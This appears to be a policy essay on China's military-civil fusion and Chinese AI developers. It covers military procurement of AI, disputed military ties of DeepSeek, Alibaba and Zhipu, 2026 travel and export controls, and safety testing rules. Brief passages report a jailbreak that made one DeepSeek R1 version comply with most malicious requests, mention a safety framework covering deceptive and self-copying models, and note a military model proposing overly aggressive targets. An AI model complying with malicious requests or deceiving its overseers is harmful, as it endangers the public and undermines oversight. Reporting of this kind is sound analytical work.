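Several of China's leading AI developers were founded after President Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion, the sharing of civilian technology with the armed forces, a national strategy. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, dates from 2019, Shanghai AI Laboratory from 2020 and DeepSeek from 2023. Unlike OpenAI and Google, these developers have no earlier civilian period to compare with. But if formal ties to the military generally make developers secretive, the effect should be easiest to see in China.

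### The policy and its machinery

The policy has changed direction since it began. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned defense companies to make civilian goods, which would help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and under Xi Jinping it has mainly meant opening civilian technology to the military, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* dates its formal launch as a national strategy to 2015. In January 2017 China created a central commission, headed by Xi, to run it.

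In a text from that June, Xi called for "centralized and unified leadership" of the policy. The official English version, China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017), calls the policy "civil-military integration", the phrase Congress's advisers had used in 1994 for buying defense goods more cheaply. Xi's aim is much broader. Kania (2023), a China specialist who testified to a congressional commission, describes the policy as a grand strategy meant to make economic development and military modernization support each other.

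Several kinds of institution carry out the policy:

- **Defense universities.** The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are public universities that work closely with the military on research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them.
- **State laboratories.** The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs institutes for robotics, computer vision and other fields, many with national key laboratories inside them.
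- **Shared facilities.** An official science plan, translated by CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a platform for sharing research equipment and the transfer of technology in both directions.
- **Money.** Subsidies and tax breaks encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder.

Chinese law can also compel companies to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets. The Data Security Law of 2021 makes companies hand over data that the police or state security agencies need for national security, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources when it mobilizes for defense. None of these laws requires a company to bid for an ordinary military contract. The intelligence law's secrecy duty may matter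 most for safety norms, because a developer that had helped an intelligence agency could not lawfully tell the public.

Military-civil fusion has fallen well short of Beijing's ambitions. Private firms still face high barriers to military work, and state-owned companies remain protected from competition for major weapons. The TB-001 drone, made by Sichuan Tengden, is one of the first complete weapon systems that a company not owned by the state is known to have sold to the Chinese military. Beijing has also used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues think its goals have not changed, but they can't say why it uses the term less.

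### What the procurement notices show

The best public evidence of how fusion works in practice comes from military purchasing. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, and checked a sample by hand. Their "AI-related" category is broad and includes drones, simulators and logistics software as well as language models.

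In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

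Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies took more than half the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any company. The Seven Sons won 114 between them and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. Some ordinary universities also won contracts, including Shanghai Jiao Tong with 15 and Tsinghua with seven.

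The Chinese notices that give a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, while the Pentagon's four prototype agreements of July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The comparison is rough, since the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese figure leaves out everything classified. It is still some evidence against the idea that China's military is spending heavily on its private AI companies while the Pentagon is only starting to.

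Public notices are an incomplete record of contracts. The dataset lacks a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, and more than a quarter of the notices give no price. Companies that do well in public tenders can later win invitation-only contracts, which never appear in the notices. Ownership is also hard to trace, so some of the 243 "private" companies almost certainly have informal links to the state. Award notices name the supplier and the product but not the terms, so readers can't tell from them whether a Chinese developer asked for limits on how its product is used.

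The study also doesn't show that fusion caused the pattern. Many of the private suppliers were founded after 2010, when China's technology industry was booming anyway, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible. China's military would probably have turned to some of these firms for good software even without a national strategy, much as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

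Most of the main suppliers also do not build China's best language models. Only five of the 331 suppliers with a known headquarters are in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. But the data ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous.

### Which developers have military contracts?

The evidence of direct sales is strongest for iFlytek, a speech and translation company. iFlytek Digital won 20 of the AI contracts, more than any other company without reported state ownership, including one for a speech processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold its shares. The new owners were iFlytek executives, so the two companies probably remained close. In 2019, the US government put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology,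 over surveillance in Xinjiang rather than sales to the military.

DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese military are disputed. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, beyond making its models freely available. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers, and that it had provided technology services to military research institutions. Reuters could not verify the records, and DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips (Taipei Times, 2025). China's defense ministry called the accusation a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). The State Department repeated the accusation on the record that October (NDTV, *Robot Dogs, AI Drone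 Swarms*), though the repetition does not add to the evidence.

Independent researchers have confirmed that the military wants DeepSeek's models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools built on them. One request, described in ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Most of the contract winners Cheung and Lau identified were private companies other than DeepSeek, such as Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware firm cleared for classified work.

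Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a supplier can build a military tool on them without telling the company. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) concludes that the Chinese military and its suppliers have very likely used foreign companies' models in the same way. A tender that mentions DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that the company sold anything. The allegation about services to research institutions would be much stronger evidence if the US government published the records.

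The case against Alibaba rests on even less public evidence. The Pentagon added it to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026, when the list grew from about 130 names to 188. It cited Alibaba's affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*). That ministry oversees the Seven Sons, but it also sets policy for China's whole technology industry, so an affiliation with it doesn't show that a company works for the military. In November 2025, the Financial Times had reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of helping the military to target the United States, which Alibaba called "complete nonsense". Alibaba also strongly rejects the Pentagon's label (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). But when Reuters asked Alibaba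 in 2025 about military use of its Qwen models, the company declined to comment (DroneXL, 2025).

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department published no contract to support the listing.

The public record is even thinner for Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds models and studies their risks. McFaul and colleagues don't name it among the leading research suppliers. Its partner universities include Shanghai Jiao Tong, which sells to the military, but a partner's contract is little evidence of what the laboratory itself does. Because the state funds it, the laboratory also has the least obvious means of any of these developers to refuse if the military asked for its help.

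### Publication: open weights, closer control

Chinese developers publish more of their best work than American ones do. DeepSeek released R1's weights with a detailed paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, with an added section on safety tests. Alibaba, Zhipu and Shanghai AI Laboratory also regularly release weights and technical reports. iFlytek has released less and mostly sells access to its models. Like their American rivals, they all say little about their training data.

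Chinese AI developers have good commercial reasons to release their models openly. A late entrant with low prices can win users abroad by giving its model away, and foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run the model on their own hardware. Open release also benefits China's armed forces, which get the models for free.

In 2026 the state began to control both people and releases more closely. Since early in the year, top AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that some executives' spouses and children now need it too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, stresses that the requirement is not a total ban and that nobody knows whether it covers all such families. New State Council rules, in force since September 15,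 let officials stop citizens who have broken export or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country if the violation could harm China's industrial or technological security.

China already restricted foreign travel by scientists in sensitive state posts. It later extended the restrictions to people at private companies, a change Bloomberg's sources connect with Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI startup Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to undo, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Beijing apparently wanted to keep talent and technology from American competitors. A country without a military-civil fusion policy could have wanted the same, but Beijing's view of private engineers as strategic assets fits that policy well.

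The limits on releases are newer and still partly in draft. In July Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On October 16 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. As PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) describes them, the rules would:

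- ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data;
- ban exports of AI agents designed for national defense or critical infrastructure;
- allow restrictions on models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size limit, but the controls would not cover technology already public through papers or open releases, or foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry took comments until November 15, but exporters had to start registering some transfers the day it published the draft.

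A social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports this as an approval, although people outside China had long been using both companies' models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing now wants oversight when the underlying technology goes abroad. Officials could use this oversight to delay a release. There is no clear sign that they have used it to stop one so far, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that Z.ai's newest weights became available the same month.

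Part of the draft is clearly meant for safety. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. If officials apply the rules that way, they would check some dangerous open models before release, which the American testing program does not do.

The bans on defense agents and on models trained with sensitive data are the parts most closely connected to fusion. A developer that trained its main model on military data might lose the right to release it abroad. Companies with foreign customers would then have a commercial reason to keep their military work separate or leave it to others.

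### Testing: strict on content, silent on military use

China requires more of its developers before a public launch than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's safety and register with the authorities. By March 2025, companies had done so for 346 services. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, also test some models themselves by asking them questions.

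A 2024 technical standard for testing models lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and also including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The readable part of the disputed OpenAI contract document had no such pair of limits. Still, the thresholds are loose, since a model could answer one prohibited question in 20 and pass. Many of the prohibited questions are also political, and refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings, for example, doesn't make anyone safer.

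The rules don't apply to organisations that build or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model made only for the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act also exempts purely military systems.

For the most severe risks, China has relied mainly on promises from developers, which do not bind the military. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and others, and promised to publish a safety framework. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made a domestic set of commitments that included testing for dangerous behavior and keeping a safety team. Shanghai AI Laboratory went furthest, publishing a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons,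 and models that deceive people or copy themselves, and it sets "red lines" that no model should cross. That month the laboratory also published its test results for models from several countries and reported that none had crossed a red line.

Open weights let outsiders do some of the safety testing. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI works for a rival government, but anyone who doubts the result can download the model and repeat the test, which nobody outside the American government can do with the NSA's assessments.

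Less is public about how the Chinese military tests these models, but its researchers have been surprisingly frank. Cheung and Lau cite papers in which researchers at military and defense institutes complain of unstable response times, results that others could not reproduce on a poor network, and samples too small for statistical confidence. One model sometimes proposed overly aggressive target assignments. Some of the researchers want human control and stricter verification before the armed forces rely on DeepSeek. American critics raised much the same objections to the Pentagon's prototypes. Commanders may not be heeding these concerns, since The Decoder describes procurement requests with short deadlines that favor quick, cheap experiments.

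In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to AsiaOne. It is unclear whether they would use the channel to report an accident in a developer's military work.

### Safety culture: almost no evidence

Outsiders know very little about how Chinese developers treat staff who report a problem. There is no Chinese equivalent of Alex Turner's account of leaving Google DeepMind, and no large petition against military work has become public. This could mean that employees approve of the work, that they are afraid to object, or that their complaints stay inside the company.

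The available evidence is indirect. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that wants stricter AI regulation, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its summer 2025 safety index. It acknowledged that the index rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common in Chinese companies and matters less where the state already regulates. The grades therefore measure published policies more than conduct. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and that technology companies should defend society. His remarks show that an employee could voice a general worry in public, but they concerned jobs, not DeepSeek's safety tests or military users.

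Leaks to Western reporters about Chinese AI developers mostly concern travel. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Such controls could discourage people from taking a safety concern abroad, and they make it harder for Chinese researchers to attend conferences where they might hear about other developers' failures. But nobody has published an interview study or survey of staff at these companies about military work, so claims that their safety culture is better or worse than OpenAI's are guesses.

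### Does fusion make Chinese developers secretive?

The publication record mostly contradicts the claim that military-civil fusion makes Chinese AI developers more secretive. Fusion had been a national strategy for about a decade when Chinese companies became the main source of powerful open models. By then, American developers with no Pentagon contracts had already stopped publishing their powerful models. Fusion may still push developers toward secrecy, but other pressures have so far been stronger.

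A close tie between industry and the military doesn't have to reduce publication. Cheung and Lau plausibly argue that open-source systems fit Beijing's strategy of spreading AI quickly through the economy and the armed forces, so openness may itself be part of the policy.

The claim is more convincing about military work itself. DeepSeek does not discuss such work, Alibaba declined to, and the intelligence law would forbid them to reveal some kinds of cooperation. The travel limits and export rules of 2026 have also made the industry more closed. These measures are officially aimed at foreign rivals and dangerous cyber abilities, though, and they resemble Washington's June export controls on two Anthropic models.

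### Do American ties now amount to the same thing?

American developers' military ties are better documented than those of Chinese developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed agreements with the Pentagon, while nobody has published a military contract with DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. If affiliation with an industry ministry is enough to make Alibaba a "Chinese military company", a Chinese list that applied the same standard would easily include several American developers. But the difference in documentation partly reflects the openness of the American system, where reporters can sue to obtain contracts.

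| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Broad duty to assist intelligence work and keep it secret | Narrower powers, such as the Defense Production Act and surveillance orders |
| Courts | Answer to the Communist Party; no public case of an AI developer suing the military | Independent; Anthropic won one case against the Pentagon and lost another |
| Right to refuse | Companies need not bid, but no leading developer has publicly refused | Anthropic refused publicly, lost government business and stayed open |
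| Openness | Many open weights and public award notices, but little on terms or disputes | Best models closed, but lawsuits, Congress and the press expose some terms |

The clearest difference between the United States and China is in the courts. Even Chinese companies rely on American judges to challenge the Pentagon. In 2021 Xiaomi, a phone maker, sued over an earlier Pentagon list of military companies, won an injunction and got its name removed. No AI developer, Chinese or foreign, has a comparable record of challenging the Chinese military in court.

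Chinese and American developers' freedom to refuse military work is hard to compare. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for the AI contracts in their study, which suggests that China's military has plenty of willing suppliers and rarely needs to force anyone. A Chinese developer could perhaps decline by not bidding, and outsiders would never know. But it probably couldn't refuse in public and then fight the penalty in court, as Anthropic did. Beijing's reversal of the Manus sale shows that it will overrule even a purely commercial decision.

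The two systems have moved closer in other ways. In 2026 both governments restricted foreigners' access to advanced models, took an interest in models before release, and treated leading researchers as a security matter. American officials sometimes got what they wanted without a legal order, as when OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Critics of China's system usually have this kind of informal pressure in mind. An American company can still sue the government when the pressure becomes a formal penalty, but courts don't review requests that the company accepts in private.
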